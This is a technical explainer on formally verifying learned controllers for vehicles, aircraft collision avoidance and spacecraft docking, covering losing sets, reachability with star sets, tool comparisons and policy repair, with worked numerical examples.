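Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres from a wall and approaching it at 4 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and it chooses a new acceleration every half second. A rule that only requires the vehicle to stay short of the wall until its next decision forbids no acceleration here, since even at full acceleration the vehicle would still be 2.75 metres away.

But if the vehicle coasts for that half second, it can no longer avoid the wall. Braking at $b$ from speed $v$ takes $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, which here is $16/4 = 4$ metres. After coasting, the vehicle has only 3 metres left and hits the wall at 2 metres per second even under full braking. The one-step rule does not rule out every action until one second after the vehicle began to coast, when the wall is 1.25 metres away.

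For this vehicle, the losing set $L$ (the states from which a forbidden state is unavoidable) contains every state in which the distance to the wall is less than $v^2/(2b)$. It turns the state constraint into a set of forbidden actions for each state $s$:

$$F(s) = \{a : \text{the step from } s \text{ under } a \text{ touches a forbidden state or ends in } L\}.$$

Every state outside $L$ has at least one action not in $F(s)$, because otherwise the state would be in $L$. If the policy never chooses an action in $F(s)$ from any state outside $L$, each step from such a state also ends outside $L$, so the vehicle stays safe for as long as it runs. Checking the policy one decision at a time therefore proves a closed-loop property, provided that the model of the vehicle is right.

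For an acceleration $a$ held for half a second, the new speed is $4 + 0.5a$ and the new distance is $5 - 2 - 0.125a$. The vehicle can still stop if

$$3 - 0.125a \;\ge\; \frac{(4 + 0.5a)^2}{4},$$

which simplifies to $a^2 + 18a + 16 \le 0$. The relevant root is $-9 + \sqrt{65} \approx -0.94$, and the other, near $-17$, is far beyond what the brakes can do. Every acceleration above about −0.94 m/s² is therefore forbidden, including coasting and gentle braking.

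In general, for distance $d$, speed $v$ and decision interval $T$, the highest safe acceleration is

$$a_{\max}(d, v) = \sqrt{\frac{b^2}{4} - \frac{bv}{T} + \frac{2bd}{T^2}} - \frac{v}{T} - \frac{b}{2},$$

as long as the vehicle does not come to a halt within the step. At 4 metres per second this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Highest safe acceleration |
|---|---|
| under 4 m | none: the state is in the losing set |
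| 4 m | −2 (full braking) |
| 5 m | −0.94 |
| 6 m | 0 (coasting) |
| 7 m | 0.85 |
| 8.5 m or more | 2 (any action is safe) |

The policy's choice of action matters only at distances between 4 and 8.5 metres, because no action can avoid a forbidden state when the distance is shorter, and none can lead to one within one step when it is longer.

$a_{\max}$ is a curved function of distance and speed, so a verifier can again divide the states into small boxes and apply the strictest threshold in each, which is the one at the shortest distance and highest speed. In the box covering distances of 5 to 5.5 metres and speeds of 3.5 to 4 metres per second, that threshold is −0.94, although an acceleration of 0.66 would still be safe at 5.5 metres and 3.5 metres per second.

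### The pursuit game

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), applies this approach to a simplified two-dimensional game. Two aircraft start a fixed distance apart and fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed. At each time step, both choose a vertical acceleration. The intruder steers to intercept the ownship and can accelerate at up to 0.15 pixels per second squared in either direction. The ownship can accelerate at up to 0.2 and has to escape while changing altitude as little as possible.

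The team trained the ownship's policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output. Its units use hard tanh, a function made of three straight pieces, so the team could write the network exactly as linear constraints with case distinctions for the logic solver Z3. The 32 hidden units allow up to $3^{32}$ combinations of pieces, about 1.9 quadrillion, but far fewer occur within a small region of inputs.

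An earlier APL project built a fallback controller that takes over when the main controller is about to make a fatal choice. The two controllers can interfere with each other and keep the vehicle from reaching its goal, so the laboratory also wanted guarantees for the network itself (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021, *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*).

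Because the game has an opponent, the losing set has to include every state from which the ownship cannot *guarantee* its escape. A simplified version of the game shows what this set looks like. Let $\tau$ be the number of seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally, and let $m$ be the ownship's height above the intruder at that moment if neither accelerated any further. The ownship can accelerate away at 0.2 and the intruder can follow at 0.15, so by the time they meet the ownship gains $\tfrac12 (0.2 - 0.15)\,\tau^2 = 0.025\,\tau^2$ pixels. If they must be at least $r$ pixels apart at that moment, the losing set is

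$$|m| < r - 0.025\,\tau^2.$$

With $r = 10$, chosen for illustration, the losing set is empty at 20 seconds but contains every state with $|m| < 7.5$ at 10 seconds. A full treatment must also require the aircraft to stay vertically apart for as long as they overlap horizontally.

Suppose that the ownship decides once a second and that $m = 9$ with 10 seconds left. Against an intruder accelerating upward at 0.15, an acceleration $u$ changes $m$ by $9.5\,(u - 0.15)$ over the next second. The new $m$ must be at least $10 - 0.025 \times 9^2 = 7.975$, so every acceleration below about 0.042 is forbidden. This includes flying level, which would lose the game.

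### Checking only the critical states

Genin and colleagues sort the states into four classes. These classes come from the fallback controller that Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues designed in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. The right-hand column shows how the classes apply to the simplified game with 10 seconds left.

| Class | Meaning | Projected height difference |
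|---|---|---|
| Safeable | The ownship can still guarantee its escape at the next step, whatever it does now | 11.3 or more |
| Critical | It can do so only if it acts correctly now | 7.5 to 11.3 |
| Unsafe | No action guarantees escape, though the intruder may fail to exploit this | under 7.5 |
| Fail | A collision is happening or unavoidable | part of the range under 7.5 |

The last two classes together make up the losing set. Only critical states need checking, because no action is forbidden in a safeable state, and a policy that acts correctly in every critical state never enters the losing set from outside.

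The team divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict into 23.2 million cubes. They replaced the curved boundaries of the critical region with a constant bound for each grid square, chosen on the cautious side, which left 185,000 potentially critical cubes, or 0.8% of the total. For each of these, Z3 searched for a state in which the network's acceleration broke the bound. (The slides do not name the network's fourth input, which a complete proof would have to cover as well.)

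Z3 proved the network safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes, about 12%. Over 90% of the others had a counterexample, so coarse bounds can explain only a small part of the failures. In *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, Genin describes the condition that the solver checks as conservative. The study therefore demonstrates a method of proof but does not prove that this policy avoids collisions.

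Genin and colleagues regard it as encouraging that only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever visited a critical cube. This figure is little evidence of how the policy would fare against an intruder that deliberately steers towards its weak points, which is the kind of opponent assumed in defining the losing set. It is also not a collision rate, because a policy can pass through a critical cube and act correctly there.

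### Where a policy has to switch

Some counterexamples may be impossible to remove by training. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, found such cases in VerticalCAS, the system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. They apply the word "safeable" to advisories instead of states. An advisory is safeable if, after the pilot follows it for one second, a stronger or opposite advisory can still prevent a collision. The network must not give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists.

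Reluplex ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them (9.4%). About two thirds of these involved the advisory "clear of conflict", in some cases when a collision was imminent. Many others lay on the boundary between two advisories. In one example, the region where "climb" is unsafeable meets the region where "descend" is unsafeable at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. The network would have to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point, which an approximation of a lookup table is unlikely to do.

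The problem is worse for a network that outputs one acceleration, as in the APL game, because its output cannot jump from a climb to a descent. In the simplified game with 20 seconds left, the losing set is empty. One second later, it contains every state with $|m| < 0.975$. If the intruder flies straight during that second, $m$ becomes $m + 19.5u$. For a continuous network, the new $m$ varies continuously with the ownship's starting height. It is negative if the ownship starts far enough below the intruder and positive if it starts far enough above, so it is zero at some height in between. From that height, the policy enters the losing set, although a full climb or a full descent would have avoided it.

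Networks built from linear layers and ReLU or hard tanh units are continuous, so training cannot remove this counterexample. The APL game also has such a state if encounters start early enough. That would explain a few failures near the switch, but it would hardly explain the failures in most of the critical cubes.

Julian and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement to cover only states where at least two advisories are safeable, a region they call "safeable2". The network could then switch anywhere within a small region. They leave open whether proving the relaxed requirement would still guarantee safety.

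### When the losing set is only approximate

The vehicle's losing set has a simple formula, but most systems have no such formula, and for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can compute the set exactly. Engineers therefore use a set that is either too large or too small. Misjudging the vehicle's brakes shows the difference, again at 5 metres and 4 metres per second:

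| Assumed braking | Assumed stopping distance | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² (losing set too large) | 5.33 m | the state counts as lost |
| 2 m/s² (correct) | 4 m | at most −0.94 |
| 3 m/s² (losing set too small) | 2.67 m | at most 0.41 |

A losing set that is too large contains the true one. A policy that starts outside the larger set and never enters it therefore never enters the true set either, so the proof is sound. However, the proof covers fewer starting states, and some violations are false alarms.

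An over-approximation can also leave a state with no permitted action. Suppose an engineer adds to the true losing set every state within 5 metres of the wall at more than 2 metres per second. From 5.1 metres and 4 metres per second, full braking takes the vehicle to 3.35 metres and 3 metres per second, which is inside the enlarged set. Every other available action also leads into that set, so no policy can pass the check from this state, although full braking would stop the vehicle 1.1 metres from the wall. A grid can cause the same problem when it marks a whole cell as losing because one corner is.

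If the losing set is too small, a policy that enters it has still made a real mistake, because nothing can save the vehicle from there. But passing the check does not show that the rest of the run is safe. In the last row of the table, for example, the rule permits coasting, which leads to a crash at 2 metres per second.

The precision of the boundary doesn't always matter. Julian and colleagues replaced the curved edges of their unsafeable regions with straight segments. They tried five segment lengths, placing each on the cautious side of the curve in one version and on the other side in another. Each of the ten versions gave 1,476 counterexamples in a test of 143,048 queries.

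In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, which gives a set of actions already proved safe for each state, and an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while it follows the envelope. The verifier then has to prove only that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the invariant. Their tool first replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear ones. If this produces a possible counterexample, the tool isolates a region around it where each ReLU stays either active or inactive, so the network is linear, and tests the original conditions there.

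The tool checked eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs and proved two of them safe against an intruder in level flight, in 17 and 21 minutes. For one of the two, which applies after the advisory "do not climb", the linear conditions alone gave false counterexamples, so the proof needed the exact test. Each of the other six networks had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The proofs do not cover "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found. When the intruder could climb or descend, the two networks proved safe for level flight also had counterexamples.

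### Repairing a policy that fails

When a proof fails, the engineer has to fix the policy. If the exact losing set were known, it would be enough to replace every action that steps into it. Replacing only the actions that lead directly to a forbidden state would not be enough for the vehicle, because the policy would change only at 1.25 metres from the wall, when it is too late. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, look for a repair when only the forbidden states are known.

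The ReachECO method computes boxes that enclose all reachable states, step by step, until a box contains a possible violation. It then tries other actions. For the vehicle, it would find no safe action at 1.25 metres, so it would go back one decision to 3 metres and look for two safe steps in a row. That would fail too, so it would go back to 5 metres and look for three, which full braking achieves. Along the way, ReachECO adds a box to its losing set if every available action leads from it into states already known to be lost. The set contains only lost states but may not contain all of them, so it cannot prove safety by itself. ReachECO proves safety by recomputing the reachable states under the repaired policy.

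ReachECO works on policies that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each, so repairs for different failures can conflict if they need different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for a choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs, with priority given to choices close to the original policy. If none exists, the search goes back further. Changing one cell's action leaves the policy the same everywhere else, whereas retraining a conventional network can change its output anywhere. Because the method relies on these cells, it does not apply directly to ordinary ReLU policies.

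In the first experiment, a car follows another and must not hit it. The losing set has the same form as the vehicle's, but with distance and speed measured relative to the car in front. The maximum braking is 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, so the example is more a test of the algorithm than a realistic model of driving. Before repair, the five trained policies crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. After repair with the exact losing set, none crashed, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. ReachECO also proved the repaired policies safe for unlimited time.

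The time needed for repair and verification depended heavily on what the method knew about the losing set. These averages are for starting distances of up to 30 metres:

| Losing set available to ReachECO | Time |
|---|---|
| Forbidden states only, never extended | 163 s |
| Forbidden states, extended during the repair | 29 s |
| A smaller set than the true one, computed beforehand | 11 s |
| The exact set | 3 s |

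For distances of up to 100 metres, some searches would have had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which was too far to try 11 accelerations at every step. Kresse and colleagues therefore allowed only full braking as a replacement, and repair and verification took 19 seconds. The repair changed the policy's action in 12.6% of states, compared with 8.2% when the method used the exact losing set and a wider choice of actions.

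Two alternatives that retrain the policy on its failures also reached a proof, but both needed the exact losing set. One took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states, and the other took 1,760 seconds and changed it in 48%. A third method retrained without the losing set, and all five runs still produced crashes.

In the second experiment, a spacecraft has to dock without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. ReachECO certified three policies in 15 to 65 minutes. It changed no cells in one, 5 in another and 3,309 (less than 0.001% of the total) in the third. Before those changes, the third policy had broken the limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the region to be certified.

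In the third experiment, a car steers around two obstacles. The original policy completed 1,000 random runs without a collision, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired policy passed verification. Most searches went only one step ahead, but 88 needed two steps and 7 needed three. Some of the changed cells lie where the sampled runs almost never went. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the policy had rare failures there or the computed boxes were too large.

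If the search reaches the starting states without finding a repair, ReachECO returns "unknown". A safe policy may still exist, because the reachable boxes are over-approximations and the search may have tried only some of the actions. Each of the three tasks has two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

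## A distance constraint over time in emergency braking

An engineer who checks a policy one decision at a time needs the losing set, or a good approximation of it, to prove that a vehicle stays safe. The engineer can instead compute the reachable states step by step and check them against the constraint, as in the VerticalCAS proof. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) does this for a car's emergency braking system.

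### The car and its constraint

The car is travelling at constant speed when it detects a stationary vehicle up to 100 metres ahead, and a learned controller takes over the brake. The controller takes the distance $d$ and the speed $v$ as inputs, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLUs, and outputs a braking force that the last layer clips to between 0 and 1. Tran and colleagues trained it in the driving simulator CARLA with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a second network learns to estimate how good each action is and the controller learns to choose actions with high estimates. The reward penalises collisions and stopping more than 5 metres short of the obstacle. In one run from 97.3 metres and 25.6 metres per second (92 km/h), the car stopped after 8.5 seconds, 1.9 metres short of the obstacle.

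The plant model, which describes how the car moves, is linear. With a time step $\Delta t$ of 1/15 of a second,

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k\,\Delta t,$$

where $u_k$ is the acceleration, which is negative during braking. Because the controller outputs a force, Tran and colleagues trained another network, with 80 neurons, to convert force and speed into acceleration. The verifier has to bound both networks.

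The simplest constraint would be $d > 0$. Tran and colleagues use a stricter one, based on the time to collision if the car keeps its current acceleration. This time must exceed $\tau(v)$, the time that full braking would take to stop the car. Full braking in the simulator is about 12.5 m/s², so $\tau(v) \approx v/12.5$, and the constraint amounts to

$$d > v\,\tau + \tfrac12 u\,\tau^2.$$

At 25 metres per second, the car must be more than 50 metres away if it is coasting and more than 25 metres away if it is braking fully. By the stopping-distance formula from the wall example, 25 metres is also the edge of the losing set. A car that meets the constraint is therefore outside the losing set, so full braking would still stop it in time, although the controller might not brake fully.

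### Following a set of states

A simpler controller shows how the method works and why it can fail. Once a second, this controller sets the next speed, in metres per second, to a quarter of the current distance in metres:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = d_k/4.$$

The car starts 40 to 44 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second. It never gets there. From 40 metres, the distance after $k$ seconds is $(40 + 20k)/2^k$, which is always positive, and from further away it is larger. But suppose a verifier stores only one range for the distance and one for the speed:

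| Seconds | True distance (m) | Distance computed from separate ranges (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 34 | 30 to 34 |
| 2 | 20 to 23 | 19 to 24 |
| 3 | 12.5 to 14.5 | 10.5 to 16.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 to 8.8 | 4.5 to 11.8 |
| 5 | 4.4 to 5.1 | 0.4 to 9.1 |
| 6 | 2.5 to 2.9 | −2.6 to 8.0 |

After one second, the speed is between 10 and 11 metres per second, and a car that is further away is also faster. Separate ranges for distance and speed allow a car at 30 metres to travel at 11 metres per second, which puts it at 19 metres a second later, although no real run gets closer than 20. Each step adds more impossible combinations to the set. In the long run the computed range widens by about 21% per step, and after six seconds it includes a collision.

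A *star set* avoids this by writing all the quantities in terms of the same variables. Here one variable $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 is enough. The starting distance is $42 + 2\alpha$. After one second, the distance is $32 + 2\alpha$ and the speed is $10.5 + 0.5\alpha$. Subtracting them gives $21.5 + 1.5\alpha$, which is exactly the true range of 20 to 23. In general, a star set has a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and linear constraints on the coefficients:

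$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le b \,\}.$$

For the braking system, each time step has four stages:

1. At each linear layer, the verifier multiplies the centre and basis vectors by the weights and adds the layer's constant terms to the centre. The constraints on $\alpha$ stay the same.
2. At each ReLU whose input can have either sign, it splits the star in two. One part gets the constraint that the input is at least 0 and does not otherwise change. The other gets the opposite constraint, and the verifier sets that coordinate to 0.
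3. It computes the next distance and speed from the plant equations. The state and the acceleration share the same $\alpha$, so each state stays paired with the acceleration that the controller would choose there.
4. It finds the shortest time to collision anywhere in the new set and compares it with $\tau$ for the highest speed in the set. In practice it works with the inverse of the time to collision, which is 0 when the car would stop in time.

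The new set is then the starting point for the next step. For ReLU networks and a linear plant, the sets are exact, but their number grows with every split. A faster version encloses all the stars in one box after each step. This discards the link between distance and speed from one step to the next, as the separate ranges did, but keeps all links within a step. How much precision this loses depends on the system. For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second, the boxes were almost exact for 45 steps and slightly loose for the next five. The 50 steps took 104 seconds, compared with 831 seconds for the exact version.

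An earlier method by some of the same researchers used polyhedra, which can describe the same shapes as these stars. It failed because it kept the braking force and the speed in separate sets. The network that converts force into acceleration takes both as inputs, so the verifier had to combine every force with every speed, including the lightest braking with the highest speed. After two steps, the bounds were too loose to prove anything. Plain interval bounds failed in the same way.

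### How the starting set and the horizon decide the result

Tran and colleagues proved that the constraint holds for 60 steps, or 4 seconds, from the small starting set above. To find the highest safe speed at other distances, they divided 10 to 100 metres into nine ranges and raised the top speed in each until the verifier could no longer prove safety over 50 steps (3.3 seconds). The table compares some of the results with two limits calculated from the constraint at the nearest distance in each range.

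| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Limit with full braking (m/s) | Highest speed at which a car that never brakes would pass (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| 20–30 m | 7 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| 40–50 m | 10 | 31.6 | 9.7 |
| 60–70 m | 19 | over 35 | 13.6 |
| 90–100 m | 26 | over 35 | 18.7 |

The controller's results are far below what full braking could achieve. One likely reason is the penalty for stopping early, which encourages gentle braking. In the run described above, the car decelerated at only about 3 m/s² on average. Training episodes also started at 90 to 100 km/h and about 100 metres from the obstacle, so the controller was not trained on slow starts close to it. The search stops when a proof fails, so the true limits may be higher.

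The last column shows how little a short horizon can prove. From 40 to 50 metres, a car without brakes would pass the same check at up to 9.7 metres per second, so the proof for 10 metres per second is hardly evidence that the controller brakes. Even the 60-step proof ends while the car is still moving, since the example run took 128 steps. Full braking from the end of those 60 steps would still prevent a crash, but the proof does not guarantee that the controller will brake. Safety for unlimited time usually requires a certificate, as in the spacecraft docking work.

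A smaller starting set tightens the bounds but may not extend the horizon by much. If the car with the simpler controller starts between 40 and 41 metres away instead of 40 and 44, the separate ranges stay at least 1.2 metres clear of the obstacle after six seconds. They include a collision one second later, so cutting the starting set into quarters extends the horizon by only one step.

In Tran and colleagues' second system, adaptive cruise control, the same requirement can be proved, undecided or false depending on the starting set. The car ahead brakes, and for 5 seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. For a controller with five layers of 20 ReLUs, the verifier proved this for every starting position of the lead car between 90 and 110 metres. For a controller with ten such layers, it proved this only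 for starting positions from 100 metres upwards. When the lead car started at 65 to 70 metres, simulations found violations for all four controllers tested. They found none between 70 and 110 metres, so the ten-layer controller may well be safe in the range where the proof failed.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the methods of network verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN to the controller and the plant together. Its tool, CLIPPER, represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the controller and the plant for each time step. It puts linear upper and lower bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, as it does on the network's activation functions.

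When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can split the range of a state variable, at the start or at any later step, or split on a unit of the controller. In a test on two systems with 96 pieces each, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, and took 15 to 25% longer.

By default, CLIPPER uses *concrete* reachability, which computes one box of states after another. *Symbolic* reachability instead bounds a later state by linear functions of the starting state and any disturbances. For the simpler controller above, the distance after six seconds is $0.109\,d_0 - 1.875$, where $d_0$ is the starting distance. This gives the true range of 2.5 to 2.9 metres, whereas the boxes from concrete reachability included a collision. For nonlinear systems, the linear functions are only bounds, and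 computing them requires a range for every intermediate quantity. CLIPPER therefore always runs concrete reachability first, then adds symbolic reachability at steps where the check fails.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 tasks from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifiers of dynamical systems. Simulations indicated that four of the 12 requirements are false. The table gives the time in seconds to prove the other eight. A cross marks an inconclusive result, caused by an error or loose bounds, and U marks a task the tool did not support. The published results do not mark timeouts separately.

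| Task | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA 1 (cart) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | U | U |
| Navigation 1 | 865.1 | 265.1 | × | × | U | U |
| Navigation 2 | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | × | U | U |
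| Quadrotor | × | × | × | × | U | U |
| Spacecraft docking | × | × | × | × | U | U |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 tasks and CORA solved eight. These totals include tasks with false requirements, which a tool could solve just by computing the reachable sets. Of the eight tasks whose requirements can be proved, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved. Its advantage on the unicycle and navigation tasks is probably due to its sets, which can rotate with the system, unlike CLIPPER's boxes.

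Verification has still sped up considerably since 2019. Tran and colleagues needed about 51 minutes to verify the five-layer cruise controller, splitting the work into ten pieces. CLIPPER verified a controller of the same size over the same range of starting positions in half a second, though it used a graphics processor and treated the motion between time steps more simply.

CLIPPER never split on a unit of the controller in these tasks. On the unicycle task, only seven of the controller's 500 ReLUs could be either active or inactive in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the plant, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much.

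Marzari and colleagues find verification methods hard to compare because they often make different assumptions and define correctness differently. ARCH-COMP makes closed-loop tools easier to compare by specifying the plant, controller, starting set, horizon and requirement for each task. But Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the suite contains only small controllers that receive the state directly, whereas many robots rely on cameras or lidar.

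They also tested CLIPPER on an emergency brake that uses camera images. A generative network stands in for the camera, turning the distance and four noise values into an image. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, of which 3,868 remained undecided after simulation and verification. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe. In 1,105 of them, the car is so far away or so slow that it would not reach the obstacle even if the controller never braked. Only the other 11 proofs needed bounds on the network. The remaining 2,752 cells are still undecided.

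### Training a policy that can be verified

Other researchers change the training so that a later proof is more likely to succeed. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies that a verifier can prove safe for the first $K$ steps. They start with a small $K$ and gradually increase it. A proof for $K$ steps also has to cover every earlier step, so they store the states that violated the constraint or came close, and keep training on them. If they cannot verify one policy for all starting states, they keep it for the states where they can and train another for the rest.

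On five driving and drone tasks, Wu and colleagues verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of competing methods. The policies also stayed safe in tests well beyond $K$ steps, but the proof covers only the first $K$ steps and assumes that the plant is a known ReLU network.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train directly on the computed reachable sets, without a reward from the environment. The training loss penalises sets that are large, overlap an obstacle or lie far from the goal. In one experiment, they trained two policies for a simulated wheeled vehicle, with a weight on set size of 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but the bounds were much tighter for the policy trained with the larger weight, so a fast verifier can fail to prove one of two policies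 safe even when both are equally safe in practice.

In another experiment, the vehicle had to pass two obstacles. Simulated runs of a linear policy avoided both, but the policy's bounds overlapped one. A small neural network trained in the same way reached the goal in 24 steps with its bounds clear of both obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues obtained a similar result for a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps. The loss only discourages violations, so training can still produce an unsafe policy. The guarantee comes from checking the policy after training.

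*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, by He, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses a weaker check after training. For each state in a recorded run, a verifier bounds the actions that the policy could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. The researchers then simulate nine actions from this range for one control interval, and count the state as safe if none brings the robot too close to an obstacle. The verifier proves only the bounds on the actions, and He and colleagues state that the check is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety.

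The paper's training method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, where a run's cost is the number of steps spent too close to an obstacle. The table compares VIA with TD3, a standard algorithm without a safety constraint, and RCPO, which penalises the average cost over all runs.

| Policy | Runs with a collision | States counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, simulation | 15.0% | 98.4% |
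| RCPO, simulation | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA, simulation | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| VIA, real robot | 8.0% | 99.2% |

The share of safe states is a poor predictor of collisions, although He and colleagues argue that it reveals risks that average cost misses. TD3 has a higher share than RCPO but nearly four times as many collisions. VIA's share stayed the same on the real robot, while its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%. The check covers only one interval ahead, so it has the same weakness as the one-step rule for the vehicle and the wall. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 85 to 94% of the states counted as safe, depending on the method.

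### What the proof assumes about the car

A closed-loop proof is about the plant model, and a small change to that model can reverse the result. In the TORA 1 task, a cart swings back and forth and must stay between positions −2 and 2. Without control, the continuous swing reaches only about 0.9. Akinwande and colleagues replace the continuous motion with separate steps, each adding the current rate of change multiplied by the step length, which they give as one second. At that length, the position goes from about 0.65 to 0, −1.3 and −2.6, so the cart leaves the allowed range at the third step whatever the controller does. Five tools proved the requirement, so they probably used a shorter step than the one printed.

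The braking model makes the same kind of approximation, but its error is conservative. It calculates the distance travelled in each step from the speed at the start of that step, so it slightly overestimates how far a braking car travels. For a complete stop from 25.6 metres per second, the overestimate is about 0.85 metres.

Other errors in the model could make the car look safer than it is. Tran and colleagues compared their model with a run in CARLA and found a close match, but the proof does not allow for the remaining difference. In the example run, the car stopped with 1.9 metres to spare. If the real brakes were weaker than the model's by 0.05 m/s² and the controller did not react, the car would use up that margin in 8.5 seconds. The controller would probably brake harder as the car got too close, but a proof for the original model does not show that this would be enough.

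A verifier can allow for such errors by adding a bounded disturbance to the plant at every step, which also makes the reachable sets larger. CLIPPER supports this, but only one ARCH-COMP task in the comparison, the unicycle, has a nonzero disturbance, and it is at most 0.0001. For a real car, engineers would have to measure how far the model can be wrong on wet roads, with worn brakes or with a faulty distance reading. The proof applies to the car only while the actual error stays within the bound they choose.

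## Certificates for spacecraft docking

The braking proofs cover only a few seconds, because the verifier computes the car's motion one step at a time. A certificate, a function of the state that satisfies certain inequalities, can cover unlimited time. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained and verified certificates for a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another.

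### The docking task

The spacecraft moves in a plane, with the craft it must reach fixed at the origin. Its state consists of its position $(x, y)$ in metres and its velocity $(\dot x, \dot y)$. The policy takes these four numbers as inputs, has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and outputs two thrusts, $F_x$ and $F_y$, each clipped to between −1 and 1 newton. The motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear model of two craft in nearby orbits:

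$$\ddot x = 2n\dot y + 3n^2 x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m},$$

with mass $m = 12$ kg and orbital rate $n = 0.001027$ radians per second. If the thrust stays constant during a time step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrusts. Marabou can therefore represent the policy, the clipping and the motion exactly. As in any closed-loop proof, the clipping has to be part of the query.

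A state is forbidden if the craft is too fast for its distance:

$$\sqrt{\dot x^2 + \dot y^2} > 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}.$$

The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the origin and 0.22 at 10 metres from it. One thruster at full power takes a craft from rest to 0.2 metres per second in 2.4 seconds. To make the rule piecewise linear, Mandal and colleagues replace the length of each vector with its largest projection onto a set of evenly spaced directions, and add a small correction to err on the side of caution. With 400 directions, the error is at most 0.003%. They also forbid positions more than 1 metre outside the square of starting positions.

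The original task counts the craft as docked within 0.5 metres of the origin. The proofs use a square with sides of 0.7 metres, which fits inside that circle and can be described with only linear inequalities. The craft has to enter the square at a permitted speed but does not have to stop there.

Docking was easier to learn than obeying the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs per policy, networks with two layers of 16, 32, 64 and 200 units always docked, but they obeyed the limit in 30%, 5%, 100% and 92% of runs, respectively.

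### From barrier and Lyapunov functions to one certificate

Control theorists have long used two kinds of certificate. A *barrier function* separates the states that the system can reach from the forbidden ones. A *Lyapunov function* falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction, which shows that the system approaches its goal.

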